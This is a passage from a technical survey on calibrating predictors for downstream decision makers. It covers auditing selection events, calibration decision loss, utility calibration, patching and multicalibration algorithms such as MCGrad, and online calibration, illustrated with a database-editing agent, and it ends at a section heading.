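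In practice, the auditor can run an imperfect search on half of her data and then measure the bias of the cut it finds on the other half, as she would for a single known rule. She needs the second half because the search favours cuts where chance makes the bias look large, so the bias measured on the first half tends to be overstated (the optimizer's curse). If she also finds the bias on the second half, she has a concrete utility for which the predictor fails. She learns less if the search finds nothing, since a better search might have found a biased cut.

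### When the outcome has many features

The audit needs more data when utility is not linear in the outcome. The usual solution is to add features of the outcome until utility is linear in them, as the earlier example did with a coordinate for "both actions are safe". Let m be the number of features. A utility that depends in an arbitrary way on which of 20 databases survive needs one feature for almost every combination, about a million in all. If utility rises with the share of data saved up to some unknown level and then flattens, m is infinite.

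Tang and colleagues prove that verification under the exact best response takes on the order of √m cases. The result applies when there are two actions and the auditor only has to distinguish a perfectly decision-calibrated predictor from one with an error of at least ε, for any fixed ε below 1/3. The auditor only has to be right two thirds of the time.

The argument is roughly this. Suppose the predictor uses m well-separated vectors equally often. In one world, each outcome deviates from its prediction up or down at random, independently for each case. In the other, the direction is chosen at random once for each prediction vector and stays the same for every case with that vector. The predictor is calibrated in the first world and biased in the second. In m dimensions, a single hyperplane can separate all the vectors with upward bias from all those with downward bias, so the bias harms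 some agent. But a sample can't distinguish the two worlds until it contains the same vector twice, which takes about √m cases, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two who share a birthday.

For the 20 databases, √m is about 1,000, which is manageable, but for 40 it is about a million. The result limits the auditor's ability to check a predictor, but a good predictor can still exist, since the constant forecast passes for every m.

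Tang and colleagues avoid the dependence on m by having the agent use a smooth best response, which economists call quantal response. The agent takes action a with probability proportional to e^(β·u(a, p(x))). If the predicted utility is 0.80 for editing and 0.85 for rebuilding, the agent rebuilds 62% of the time when β = 10 and 99% of the time when β = 100. Because a small change in the utility now changes the choice only slightly, a limited set of utilities can represent all of them, and the size of this set doesn't depend on m. Whenever the decision calibration error is at least ε, the audit is very likely to find a utility and a smooth rule with an error of at least ε/2.

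Under the smooth rule, the agent sometimes takes an action that it predicts to be worse. With K actions, this lowers predicted utility by at most (ln K + 1)/β. For two actions, that bound is 0.17 if β = 10 and 0.017 if β = 100. A larger β reduces the loss but brings back the abrupt switching that made the exact rule hard to audit. The agent also has to randomize when it is deployed, because an audit of the smooth rule provides little evidence about an agent that always takes the action with the highest prediction.

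### Unknown decision makers

A weather service can't list its listeners' decision rules. For a single yes-or-no outcome, Hu and Wu propose a measure that covers all of them, called calibration decision loss (CDL). In a decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent's loss from miscalibration is the average payoff it would gain if it replaced each prediction with the actual frequency of the outcome when that prediction is made. CDL is the largest loss over all such problems, with any number of actions.

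The earlier forecaster says 40% when the true frequency of rain is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The listener who cared only about being right lost nothing by trusting her. Another listener scores 1 for carrying an umbrella on a wet day and one third for carrying it on a dry day. Leaving it at home scores 0 on a wet day and 1 on a dry day. At a 40% chance of rain, both choices have an expected score of 0.6. If he settles ties by taking the umbrella, he carries it every day. On the days forecast at 40%, carrying it scores 0.47 on average, and leaving it at home would score 0.8. He loses 0.33 on half of all days, so the CDL is at least 0.17.

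An auditor doesn't have to try every decision problem, because problems with a single threshold are nearly the worst ones. Let q be the actual frequency when the prediction is p, and write (z)₊ for z when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Hu and Wu show that the CDL lies between

max over μ of E[(q − μ)₊ · 1[p ≤ μ] + (μ − q)₊ · 1[p > μ]]

and twice that amount. The expression measures how far the actual frequencies lie on the wrong side of a threshold μ. In the umbrella example it is 0.1, reached at thresholds near 40% and 60%, so the CDL is at most 0.2.

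The ECE bounds the CDL from both sides:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2·ECE.

The upper bound was derived earlier from the bias at each prediction value. For the lower bound, take an agent who announces a number a and receives a payoff of 1 − (a − y)². Trusting the forecasts reduces this agent's payoff by the average squared bias, which is at least the square of the average bias. If a forecaster has an ECE of 0.01, any agent who trusts the forecasts therefore loses at most 0.02, and possibly much less.

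The smooth calibration error gives no comparable protection. It is the largest weighted sum of the biases at each prediction, using weights that change no faster than the prediction does. Nearly equal predictions therefore get nearly equal weights, so opposite biases at those predictions cancel. For the forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99%, the smooth calibration error is about 0.0001 and the CDL is 1.

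### Measures that an auditor can estimate

The CDL has a serious practical defect because its value on a sample may not approach zero even when the predictor is perfectly calibrated. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* gives an example in which forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and are perfectly calibrated, so the true CDL is zero. In any finite sample, every forecast is different, so the observed frequency at each one is 0 or 1. The CDL calculated from the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however many days it covers. The sample ECE fails in the same way. The paper concludes that no measure can both bound the loss of every agent that takes the exact best response and approach zero on large samples from a calibrated predictor.

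One solution is to count only some of the gains an agent could make. Gopalan and colleagues compare the agent's payoff with what it could get by reinterpreting the predictions with a function from a chosen set. The amount of data needed to estimate this restricted CDL depends on the sets of predictions that such a function maps above a threshold. Let d be the VC dimension of these sets, which is the largest number of predictions they can divide in every possible way. About d/ε² cases are enough to estimate the restricted CDL to within ε, up to logarithmic factors, and any audit needs at least on the order of √d cases.

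For increasing functions, d is 1. The matching measure, cutoff calibration error, is the largest weighted bias over any interval of predictions, and an agent can gain at most twice this error from an increasing reinterpretation. But considering only increasing reinterpretations can understate the agent's loss. Suppose the forecasts are 40% and 60% and the true frequencies are reversed. The listener who cares only about being right scores 0.4. An increasing reinterpretation can raise this to at most 0.5, by treating all days alike, while swapping the two forecasts would raise it to 0.6.

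Gopalan and colleagues also show that no finite sample is enough for the set of all functions that change no faster than the prediction, even though the same limit on the weights makes the smooth calibration error easy to estimate. A function with very small ripples around 0.5 changes slowly, yet it can push any chosen predictions above 0.5 and leave the rest below. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 changes its decision at each ripple, however small, whereas a small ripple in a weight has only a small effect on the smooth calibration error.

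The other option is for the agent to respond less exactly to predictions. The 2026 paper's measure, soft-binned CDL (SCDL), assumes that the agent randomly rounds each prediction up or down to a multiple of 1/m, so that the rounded value equals the prediction on average, and then best responds to the rounded value. The number of bins m is chosen so that the rounding error roughly equals the remaining calibration error. If SCDL is at most α, an agent that rounds with this m has a swap regret of at most 4α in every decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1.

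The paper compares how quickly the sampling error of each measure shrinks as the number of cases T grows.

| Measure | Agent it protects | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | Takes the exact best response | Does not shrink |
| Cutoff calibration error | Takes the exact best response and could gain only from increasing reinterpretations | T^(−1/2) |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | Adds noise to the predictions first | T^(−1/4) |
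| Binned ECE, with about T^(1/3) bins | Rounds the predictions first | T^(−1/3) |
| SCDL | Rounds the predictions first | T^(−1/2) · log T |

No measure that protects agents in every decision problem can beat a rate of T^(−1/2), so SCDL is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Because of that factor, SCDL overtakes binned ECE only when T reaches tens of millions, ignoring constants. The practical argument for SCDL comes more from the paper's experiments, in which its estimates varied least in most settings. Unlike the cutoff error, it also tracked swap regret when the best reinterpretation was not an increasing function.

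All of these measures concern one probability. They don't cover the database agent, which compares two.

### Utility calibration

Hegazy and colleagues reduce a prediction with many coordinates to one number, the utility the user expects. Write u(p(x), y) for the utility the user gets after acting on the prediction, and v(x) for the value the prediction implies. The utility calibration error is

max over intervals I of |E[(u(p(x), y) − v(x)) · 1[v(x) is in I]]|.

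The auditor sorts the cases by predicted utility, keeps a running total of the differences between predicted and actual utility, and subtracts the lowest total from the highest. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on the number of classes. For the four types of database, the agent's predicted utility is 0.4 on the tangled ones and 0.6 on the others. Both values are too high, and the measured error is 0.10.

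This test groups cases by predicted value and ignores the action, so errors on different actions can cancel, as they can in Zhao and colleagues' definition for a single utility. Hegazy and colleagues say that they aim for reliable utility estimates and do not guarantee good decisions. A builder who knows the actions should still group cases by action.

For a large class of utilities, where finding the worst one is intractable, they draw utilities at random and report the distribution of errors. They tested this on a pretrained vision transformer that classifies images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, comparing the original model with five corrected versions over ten random splits of the data. The last column below gives the largest utility calibration error for two families of utilities, one concerning the probability of each class separately and the other concerning whether the true class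 is among the K most likely.

| Correction | Binned error, most likely class (percentage points) | Binned error, average over classes (× 10⁻⁴) | Utility calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 2.47 | 12.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.1 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| Vector scaling | 3.5 | 1.55 | 3.7 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.2 | 1.12 | 5.4 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 1.4 | 1.35 | 2.6 |
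| Patching | 1.1 | 1.56 | 2.2 |

Of the five methods, isotonic regression, which fits an increasing step function to the probabilities, had the lowest binned error averaged over classes but the highest utility calibration error. Someone who chose a method by the binned error, the usual measure, would have picked the worst one for these users. Patching did well in the last column, which is less surprising because it corrected the model for exactly those utilities.

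Hegazy and colleagues then drew 1,500 random utilities from each of two broader families. Vector scaling did best of the five corrections in the family where the payoff depends on the rank the model gives the true class, and worst in the family where each class has a fixed payoff. Fixed payoffs are the same whatever the user does, so the second family can't reveal a selection effect. Random payoffs for 1,000 classes may also be unlike any real user's.

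### Binned figures for language models

Developers of language models usually report a binned calibration error. *StartLux-Decision*, by Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), reports this figure and also shows what happens when a system selects among the models' answers. The models answer questions such as whether to approve, deny or escalate a request, and give a probability for each option. All the figures are the developers' own.

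They tested the models on 7,800 generated questions with known answers. They used the probability a model gave its most likely option as its confidence, sorted the answers into 15 bins by confidence, and compared the confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. For the versions that reason in writing when unsure, the calibration error was 2.4, 3.3 and 5.2 percentage points at 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Three models from other developers had errors between 8.9 and 19.3 points.

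This measures confidence calibration, so it suits an agent that either answers or abstains, if all mistakes are equally bad. It pools all actions, so overconfident approvals can offset underconfident escalations in the same bin. It also doesn't test the probabilities of the less likely options.

Selecting among several answers causes a larger problem. Zhuang and colleagues used their 9-billion-parameter model as a verifier, which estimates the probability that a proposed answer is correct. Of the individual answers it scored between 80% and 90%, 92% were correct. When the system kept only the highest-scoring of 32 answers to each problem, 78% of the kept answers in that range were correct. In tests with 16 candidates, verifiers that had undergone ordinary calibration on individual answers still gave overconfident scores to the selected answers in 111 of 113 generator-verifier pairs.

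Part of the cause is the optimizer's curse. The scores of the rejected answers also help predict whether the selected answer is correct. If the best of 32 answers scores only 85%, the problem is probably hard, because the other 31 scored even lower. Among answers scored between 80% and 90%, accuracy was 76% when the competing answers had low average scores and 98% when they had high ones.

Zhuang and colleagues then audited the selected answers. They used the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact interval for proportions, to look for confidence thresholds above which at most 5% of answers would be wrong. With 16 candidates, thresholds set on individual answers let through too many errors in 44 of 67 pairs, while thresholds set on the selected answers did so in none.

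Pooling can hide failures here too. In one test on difficult decisions in Chinese, the smallest of the three models sent 10% of its questions to a written-reasoning route. With an ordinary threshold set for a 5% error rate, about 28% of the accepted answers from that route were wrong. When the developers certified each route separately, no threshold for the reasoning route met the 5% target, so the system accepted none of its answers.

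## Correcting a predictor on a fixed dataset

An audit that finds a bias on a selection event also shows how large the correction should be. If edits turn out to be safe 7 percentage points less often than predicted, the builder can apply a patch that lowers the predicted probability that editing is safe by 0.07 for every database the agent edits. A patch may change the agent's choices, so the builder has to audit the predictor again afterwards. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm alternates between auditing and patching until the audit finds no large bias.

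### One round of patching

The algorithm takes a trained predictor and a separate set of cases with known outcomes. It corrects the predictor toward decision calibration for every agent that has K actions and best responds to its predictions. Each such agent's choices divide the cases into K selection events, one per action. Each round of the algorithm has three steps.

1. Find the division into K events with the largest total bias, weighting each event by its share of the cases.
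2. On each event, subtract the mean prediction from the mean outcome, coordinate by coordinate.
3. Add the difference to every prediction in that event. If a coordinate leaves the range from 0 to 1, move it back to the nearest end.

The algorithm stops when the largest total in step 1 is at most ε. A builder who serves one agent with a known rule can skip the search, because there is only one division to check.

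In symbols, let S_a be the event on which the agent takes action a, and P_a its share of the cases. The shift on S_a is

d_a = E[y − p(x) | S_a],

and the total in step 1 is Σ_a P_a‖d_a‖, where ‖d_a‖ is the length of the shift vector.

### Why the rounds come to an end

A patch could fix one event and spoil another, so one might worry that the builder would go round in circles. But every round lowers the predictor's squared error. On the event S_a, the error falls by

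E[‖y − p(x)‖² − ‖y − p(x) − d_a‖² | S_a] = 2d_a · E[y − p(x) | S_a] − ‖d_a‖² = ‖d_a‖².

The last step holds because d_a is defined as the average of y − p(x) on the event. Moving a coordinate back into the range from 0 to 1 can only reduce the error further, since the outcomes lie in that range. Over all cases, a round therefore lowers the squared error by at least

Σ_a P_a‖d_a‖²,

which is the squared bias on each event weighted by how often the event occurs.

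While the algorithm is running, Σ_a P_a‖d_a‖ is greater than ε. The shares P_a add up to 1, and an average of squares is at least the square of the average, so each round lowers the error by more than ε². The squared distance between two probability vectors is at most 2, so the algorithm runs for at most 2/ε² rounds. Zhao and colleagues use a looser inequality, with an extra factor of K, and state the limit as order K/ε². Neither limit depends on the number of classes or on how many different vectors the predictor uses.

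The constant forecast is decision calibrated for every rule, but it is useless. The proof also shows that patching an informative predictor can't lead to it if that would raise the squared error.

### Searching with gradients

Finding the worst division is the hard step, as it was for the auditor. Small changes to an agent's utilities usually move no case from one event to another, so the measured bias stays the same and gives no hint about where to look next. Zhao and colleagues therefore let each case belong partly to every event, much as a smooth best response divides its choice among the actions. With a weight vector w_a for each action, the membership of case x in event a is

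b_a(x) = e^(w_a·p(x)) / Σ_c e^(w_c·p(x)).

This is the softmax function. The bias now changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient ascent can be used to increase it. Very large weights bring back the ordinary selection events, so a predictor with little bias for every choice of weights also has little bias on those events.

Partial membership complicates the correction. A database that counts 60% as an edit and 40% as a rebuild receives 60% of one shift and 40% of the other, so the builder can't calculate the two shifts separately. Let R_a = E[(y − p(x)) b_a(x)] be the weighted bias for action a, and D_ac = E[b_a(x) b_c(x)] the overlap between actions a and c. The shifts U_c have to satisfy

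Σ_c D_ac U_c = R_a for every action a,

and the new prediction is p(x) + Σ_c b_c(x) U_c. If every membership is 0 or 1, there is no overlap between different actions, and each U_a is simply the mean bias d_a.

The softmax version runs until Σ_a ‖R_a‖² is less than ε²/K, which is a stricter test than requiring a total bias below ε. A round may lower the error by as little as ε²/K, so the limit here is of order K/ε² rounds. The limit assumes that each search finds the worst weights, but a gradient search may get stuck and miss them.

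### Repairing the database agent's predictor

The predictor for the four types of database was calibrated for each action separately but still misled the agent. The agent uses one known rule, which breaks ties in favor of editing, so each round corrects the predictions on that rule's two selection events. The table gives the prediction for each type, the agent's choice, and the average predicted and actual safety of those choices. The last column gives the squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities, averaged over the four types.

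| Round | Quiet | Simple | Tangled | Busy | Predicted safety | Actual safety | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.600, 0.400) edit | (0.600, 0.600) edit | (0.400, 0.400) edit | (0.400, 0.600) rebuild | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.080 |
| 1 | (0.533, 0.467) edit | (0.533, 0.667) rebuild | (0.333, 0.467) rebuild | (0.600, 0.400) edit | 0.567 | 0.500 | 0.053 |
| 2 | (0.467, 0.533) rebuild | (0.600, 0.600) edit | (0.400, 0.400) edit | (0.533, 0.467) edit | 0.517 | 0.550 | 0.044 |
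| 3 | (0.400, 0.600) rebuild | (0.622, 0.578) edit | (0.422, 0.378) edit | (0.556, 0.444) edit | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.041 |
| True values | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.4) | | | |

At the start, the agent rebuilds only busy databases, so the first round corrects the predictions for that type exactly. The other three types share one correction, which lowers the prediction for editing and raises the one for rebuilding, each by 0.067. The agent now rebuilds simple and tangled databases, where the two predictions had been tied, and edits busy ones. The bias is zero on the old selection events, but the agent's new choices define new events, and on those its choices are still less safe than predicted.

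After the second round, the agent chooses as well as it would if it knew the true probabilities, and it is safe 55% of the time. But it expects to be safe only 51.7% of the time. The third round raises the predicted figure to 55%, and a further audit finds no bias on either event.

The predictions for simple and tangled databases are still poor. The predicted safety of editing is 0.622 for simple databases and 0.422 for tangled ones, while the true values are 0.8 and 0.2. As before, these errors don't affect the agent's choice, and they now cancel over all the databases it edits. Patching reduces the average squared error, but it can make some predictions worse. The first round lowered the prediction for editing a simple database from 0.6 to 0.533, away from the true 0.8.

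The repair also worsens calibration for other users. The original predictor had an ECE of zero for each action, and the repaired one has an ECE of 0.11. Consider an agent that edits when the predicted safety of editing is at least 0.5 and otherwise hands the job to a person. With the original predictor, it expected 60% of its edits to be safe, and 60% were. With the repaired predictor, it expects 59% to be safe, and 70% are. A builder who serves both agents should patch the predictor on both agents' selection events.

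To use the repaired predictor on a new case, the builder has to keep every patch and apply them in order. For example, a busy database starts at (0.4, 0.6), which puts it in the rebuild event for the first patch. That patch moves it to (0.6, 0.4), so it receives the shift for edits in the second and third rounds. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes that the published pseudocode for multicalibration leaves out this list of updates, although the corrections can't be applied to new data without it.

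### Patching groups as well as selection events

Patching a predictor on a rule's selection events leaves some errors that matter to an agent that reads features. For example, the earlier predictor rates the safety of editing at 0.5 or 0.7, and its errors on live databases offset its errors on the others. If an agent edits at 0.7 and hands the job over at 0.5, both selection events are free of bias, so there is nothing to patch. The original algorithm from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* checks each combination of group and prediction value and shifts the predictions wherever the bias is too large. Each shift lowers the squared error for the same reason as before.

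Correcting one combination at a time can merge groups that had different predictions. Live databases with a prediction of 0.5 are safe 70% of the time, and those with a prediction of 0.7 are safe 50% of the time. If the builder first raises the 0.5s to 0.7, both groups have the same prediction and together are safe 60% of the time, so the next correction moves them all to 0.6. The predictions for live databases are now calibrated, but the agent can no longer use them to tell the two groups apart.

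*Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, by Globus-Harris and colleagues, corrects all the prediction values in the same round. For each value, it fits an ordinary regression to the cases that share it and replaces the value with the regression's output. In this example, a regression that can use the live flag recovers the true probabilities. It replaces the 0.5s with 0.7 for live databases and 0.45 for others, and the 0.7s with 0.5 and 0.75 respectively.

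They also work out how much error each correction removes. Suppose a function h reveals a bias α at the value v, so that E[h(x)(y − v) | p(x) = v] = α. Adding ηh(x) to the prediction lowers the squared error at v by 2ηα − η²E[h(x)² | p(x) = v]. The best choice of η makes this

α² / E[h(x)² | p(x) = v].

If h marks a group, this equals the group's share of the cases at v, multiplied by the squared bias on the group, which is the same quantity as for a selection event.

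Regression produces many new values, and too few cases might share a value to measure its bias. Globus-Harris and colleagues therefore round the predictions to a grid after each iteration. But on a grid of tenths, the corrected 0.45 has to become 0.4 or 0.5, which either doubles the correction or cancels it. A finer grid preserves the correction but leaves fewer cases at each value.

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) analyses a method that rounds predictions only once, at the end. In each iteration, a regression takes the features x and the current prediction u as inputs and outputs a new prediction. The method stops when an iteration reduces the squared error by no more than a set amount. If the regression can express the update u + ηb(x) for every function b in the chosen class, the final predictor is multiaccurate for that class. If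 it can also restrict an update to cases whose current prediction lies in a given interval, the final predictor is multicalibrated after rounding.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove that the last rounding step is necessary in general. Without it, tiny differences between predictions can produce a large calibration error, as they did for the forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501. The method doesn't necessarily need less data than repeated rounding, because the regression is over a richer class of functions.

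### Early tests on image classifiers

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues tried the softmax version on the network from their hospital simulation. The network classifies photographs of skin lesions from the HAM10000 dataset with about 90% accuracy. They used about 15% of the images to correct it and 10% to test it. They applied temperature scaling before patching because every method they tried worked better after it. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme.

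They then drew 500 random loss functions with three actions each and compared the loss an agent would expect from the predictions with the loss it incurred. Both the average and the worst gap shrank, and about five rounds were enough. The improvement was greater than with Dirichlet calibration, which fits one transformation to the whole probability vector. For the hospital deciding whether to treat, the predicted loss almost matched the true loss after patching.

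The decisions improved much less than the estimates of their value. The average loss fell slightly, and the network's accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. With five actions instead of three, the corrections began to overfit sooner, that is, to fit chance features of the images used for patching.

A second test used pretrained ImageNet classifiers with between 10 and 1,000 classes. Zhao and colleagues corrected these on 40,000 images and tested them on another 10,000. Patching reduced the gap even with 1,000 classes, but it needed more rounds, helped less and was more likely to overfit than with fewer classes. This is expected because with three actions and 1,000 classes, each round estimates 3,000 shifts. Dirichlet calibration worked with 10 classes but did much worse with 1,000.

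These early results are encouraging, but random losses may not resemble any real agent's utilities. The experiments also don't test selection rules that use features, since the losses depend only on the image's class and the action.

### When a separate multicalibration step helps

Hansen, Devic and colleagues published the largest comparison of methods for correcting a predictor's calibration on groups in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024). They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. Each dataset had between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as people over 60 or reviews that mention books. They measured a smoothed version of the ECE on the worst group.

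On tabular datasets, models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be well calibrated on the groups too, and multicalibration post-processing gave neural networks no statistically significant improvement. Each pair of figures below gives the worst group's error and then the overall accuracy on MEPS, a dataset about medical visits. Isotonic regression does not use group membership.

| Original model | Uncorrected | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
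|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086, 86.4% | 0.104, 83.5% | 0.089, 86.4% |
| Random forest | 0.083, 86.3% | 0.104, 83.5% | 0.084, 86.2% |
| Support vector machine | 0.186, 85.7% | 0.104, 83.5% | 0.218, 84.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287, 71.4% | 0.104, 83.5% | 0.122, 83.1% |

Multicalibration helped the two badly calibrated models in the lower rows. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression achieved nearly as much.

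The middle column is the same for every model. Hansen and colleagues used validation results to choose how much of the training data to reserve for the correction, with options up to 100%. The chosen setting probably reserved all of it, which would have left the original model no training data. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 17% of the cases in this dataset are positive, so always predicting "no" would be right about 83% of the time, and the multicalibrated predictor was hardly more accurate.

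This trade-off arises because a neural network usually fits its training data so closely that it shows little bias there, so the correction has to use cases the network hasn't seen. On a dataset of mortgage applications, reserving 40% of the training data for the correction gave the lowest error on the worst group. Reserving 10% gave the highest accuracy, about two percentage points higher than reserving 40%.

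Results were better on images and text, where there was more data. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. For a model that detects cancer in tissue images, that error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a language model that detects toxic comments, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression did better, reducing it to 0.032. The largest language model had only 90 million parameters, so these results may not carry over to current ones.

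Hansen and colleagues also found that the multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings and often needed a long search over them to avoid overfitting. Someone with a well-calibrated model for tabular data should therefore check its calibration on each group before setting aside training data to correct it.

### A correction method in production

Tax and colleagues developed MCGrad for use at Meta, where engineers often couldn't say which groups to protect, so the user lists features instead. The method fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. The trees receive the listed features and the model's current prediction, so they can find groups such as "live databases with a predicted safety between 0.8 and 0.9".

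As with the database agent, one correction isn't enough, so MCGrad repeats the fit with the updated predictions. When Tax and colleagues stopped it after one round, the multicalibration error more than doubled on 6 of 11 public datasets. On four large census datasets, the full method ran for 20 to 35 rounds.

Two safeguards limit overfitting. The method holds out some cases and stops when the log loss on them rises. (The log loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to what happened.) It also keeps the original model if the first round doesn't help.

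The other safeguard concerns very high and very low predictions. A sample may contain no positive outcomes among the cases with the lowest predictions, and a tree could then push their probabilities to zero. MCGrad therefore requires the sum of p(x)(1 − p(x)) over the cases in each final branch of a tree to be at least 20. A branch needs about 80 cases if their predictions are near 0.5, but about 2,000 if they are near 0.01.

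On the 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a logistic regression by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original multicalibration algorithm. These figures cover a very large collection of groups that Tax and colleagues generated from the features. On the few groups that Hansen and colleagues had defined, the reductions were 54%, 16% and 36% respectively. The results look much more favourable than those of Hansen and colleagues, but the measures differ because Tax and colleagues divide each bias by its standard error, so a small bias counts heavily in a dataset with millions of cases.

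Meta tested MCGrad on 27 models that served live traffic and already used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to a model's scores. In randomized comparisons, the MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of them and replaced the existing version. On test data for another 120 production models, MCGrad improved the binned ECE for 86% and the log loss for 89%. The median reduction was 54% for the ECE and 1.4% for the log loss.

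Some models became worse. In a later sample of 65 models, the ECE rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures in the first sample and traced most of those to engineers' mistakes, such as drawing training and test data from different populations. A method that stops when it sees no gain on its own validation data can't protect against such mistakes.

The tests on live traffic also show that MCGrad does more than recalibrate. Platt scaling keeps the order of a model's scores, so it can't improve a measure that depends only on that order. MCGrad improved such a measure on 24 of the 27 models, so it must have used the features to separate cases that the original model had failed to separate.

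### How much a correction can gain

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) measures how much better decisions become for agents that choose between two actions by comparing one probability with a threshold t. Neither Hansen and colleagues nor Tax and colleagues measured this improvement. The paper divides the agent's loss, relative to an agent that knows the true probabilities, into two parts.

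The calibration regret is the part that recalibration can remove, and the CDL is based on it. Let c be the actual frequency of the outcome among the cases with prediction p. The calibration regret is zero if p and c are on the same side of t. Otherwise it is |c − t|, with payoffs scaled so that the agent's advantage from acting differs by 1 between the two outcomes.

The grouping regret comes from treating different cases alike. Let G be the variance of the true probabilities among the cases that share a prediction. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the grouping regret is at most

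½(√(G + (c − t)²) − |c − t|),

and, when c is at least t, no less than G − (1 − c)(c − t).

The predictor in this example gives every edit a safety of 0.90, although edits are less safe on live databases. If rebuilding is again safe 80% of the time, then t is 0.8, c is 0.9 and G is 0.0225. The formulas give a grouping regret between 0.0125 and 0.0401. The actual regret is 0.04, which is the gain from rebuilding the live databases. The calibration regret is zero, so no correction that uses only the prediction can recover any of this loss.

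Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the theory on six pretrained language models and 14 hate speech datasets, with 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. They estimated the calibration regret from a plot of outcomes against predictions. The estimate explained 88% of the variation in the utility gained from isotonic regression. The ECE predicted the gain poorly for all five recalibration methods they tried, because it includes biases that don't change a decision.

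They estimated the grouping regret by dividing cases with the same prediction into regions and comparing the regions' average outcomes. This method can detect only part of the variation, but the estimate explained about half of the differences in how much more further training gained than recalibration. The usual measures of calibration and accuracy explained at most a tenth.

Isotonic regression gained more utility than the other four recalibration methods and ran at least ten times faster. Retraining the model's last layer gained more, and so did training a new model on the features and the old predictions. The slowest version of the second approach took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also tried a correction in the style of multicalibration, which replaces each prediction with the average outcome among cases that have the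 same prediction and lie in the same region. It reuses the regions from the estimate of the grouping regret, so it adds almost no computing time once a builder has made that estimate, but it gained less than retraining.

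## Predictions for an agent that decides again and again

Patching uses a fixed dataset, so its guarantees hold only while the agent meets cases like those in the data. The database agent may work for years while its owner buys new systems and users change their habits. Someone who wants the agent to fail could also send it dangerous jobs just when the predictor has been rating such jobs as safe. Online algorithms update the predictor after every case and require no assumption about where the cases come from.

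Noarov and colleagues work in this setting. In round t, the predictor receives the features x_t and outputs a prediction p_t, the agent acts on it, and then the outcome y_t becomes known. An adversary may choose the features and outcomes, knowing the algorithm and everything that happened in earlier rounds. The builder supplies a list of events, such as "the agent edits" and "the agent rebuilds". Write E(x_t, p_t) for the function that equals 1 if event E occurs in round t and 0 otherwise. For every event E and coordinate i, the total bias

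Σ_t E(x_t, p_t) · (p_{t,i} − y_{t,i})

should become negligible compared with the number of rounds in which E occurs.

A deterministic predictor can't achieve this against every adversary. As Hu and Wu explain, an adversary who can work out the next prediction can set the outcome to 0 whenever the prediction is above 0.5 and to 1 otherwise, so every prediction is wrong by at least 0.5. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that choosing predictions partly at random avoids this problem. The adversary may know how likely each prediction is, but must choose the outcome without knowing which one the predictor will draw.

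### The algorithm

Each round has four steps.

1. For every event and coordinate, look up the total bias so far.
2. Give each total a weight for overestimates and a weight for underestimates. The weights add up to 1 and grow quickly with the size of the bias, so the largest biases get most of the weight.
3. Find a probability distribution over predictions that keeps the expected weighted bias close to zero or below it, whatever the outcome turns out to be.
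4. Draw a prediction from that distribution, let the agent act, observe the outcome and update the totals.

Step 3 is always possible. For example, a hypothetical agent edits in place when the predicted safety of editing is at least 0.5 and otherwise hands the job to a person. Its predictor outputs multiples of 0.01. So far, edits have been less safe than predicted, and editing would have been safer than predicted on the jobs the agent handed over. The overestimate on edits has a weight of 0.6, and the underestimate on the jobs it handed over has a weight of 0.4.

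A prediction of 0.50 leads to an edit and adds 0.6 × (0.50 − y) to the weighted bias, which is 0.3 if the edit is unsafe. A prediction of 0.49 leads to a handover and adds 0.4 × (y − 0.49), which is about 0.2 if editing would have been safe. But if the predictor outputs 0.50 with probability 0.4 and 0.49 with probability 0.6, the expected addition is

0.24 × (0.50 − y) + 0.24 × (y − 0.49) = 0.0024

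for either outcome.

The minimax theorem from game theory shows that a suitable distribution always exists. If the adversary had to announce the outcome first, the predictor could output the nearest prediction on its grid, and every difference p_i − y_i would be close to zero. In a zero-sum game, a player who can randomize does as well by moving first as by moving second. So some distribution over predictions keeps the expected weighted bias equally small when the predictor moves first.

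When only one event on the list can occur at a time, the distribution is fairly easy to compute. For each event, the algorithm finds the best prediction that would trigger it (0.50 and 0.49 in the example), then solves a linear program for the probabilities. When events can overlap, it simulates many rounds of the game between predictor and adversary, which takes longer.

Predictions can have low bias on the events and still be individually poor. If edits have so far been safer than predicted, the algorithm may output 1, because then no outcome can add to the underestimate. A builder who also wants accuracy can add events for that purpose. Noarov and colleagues do this for class probabilities, and show that the squared error then exceeds that of any model in a chosen collection by at most a small term.

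### Events that depend on the prediction

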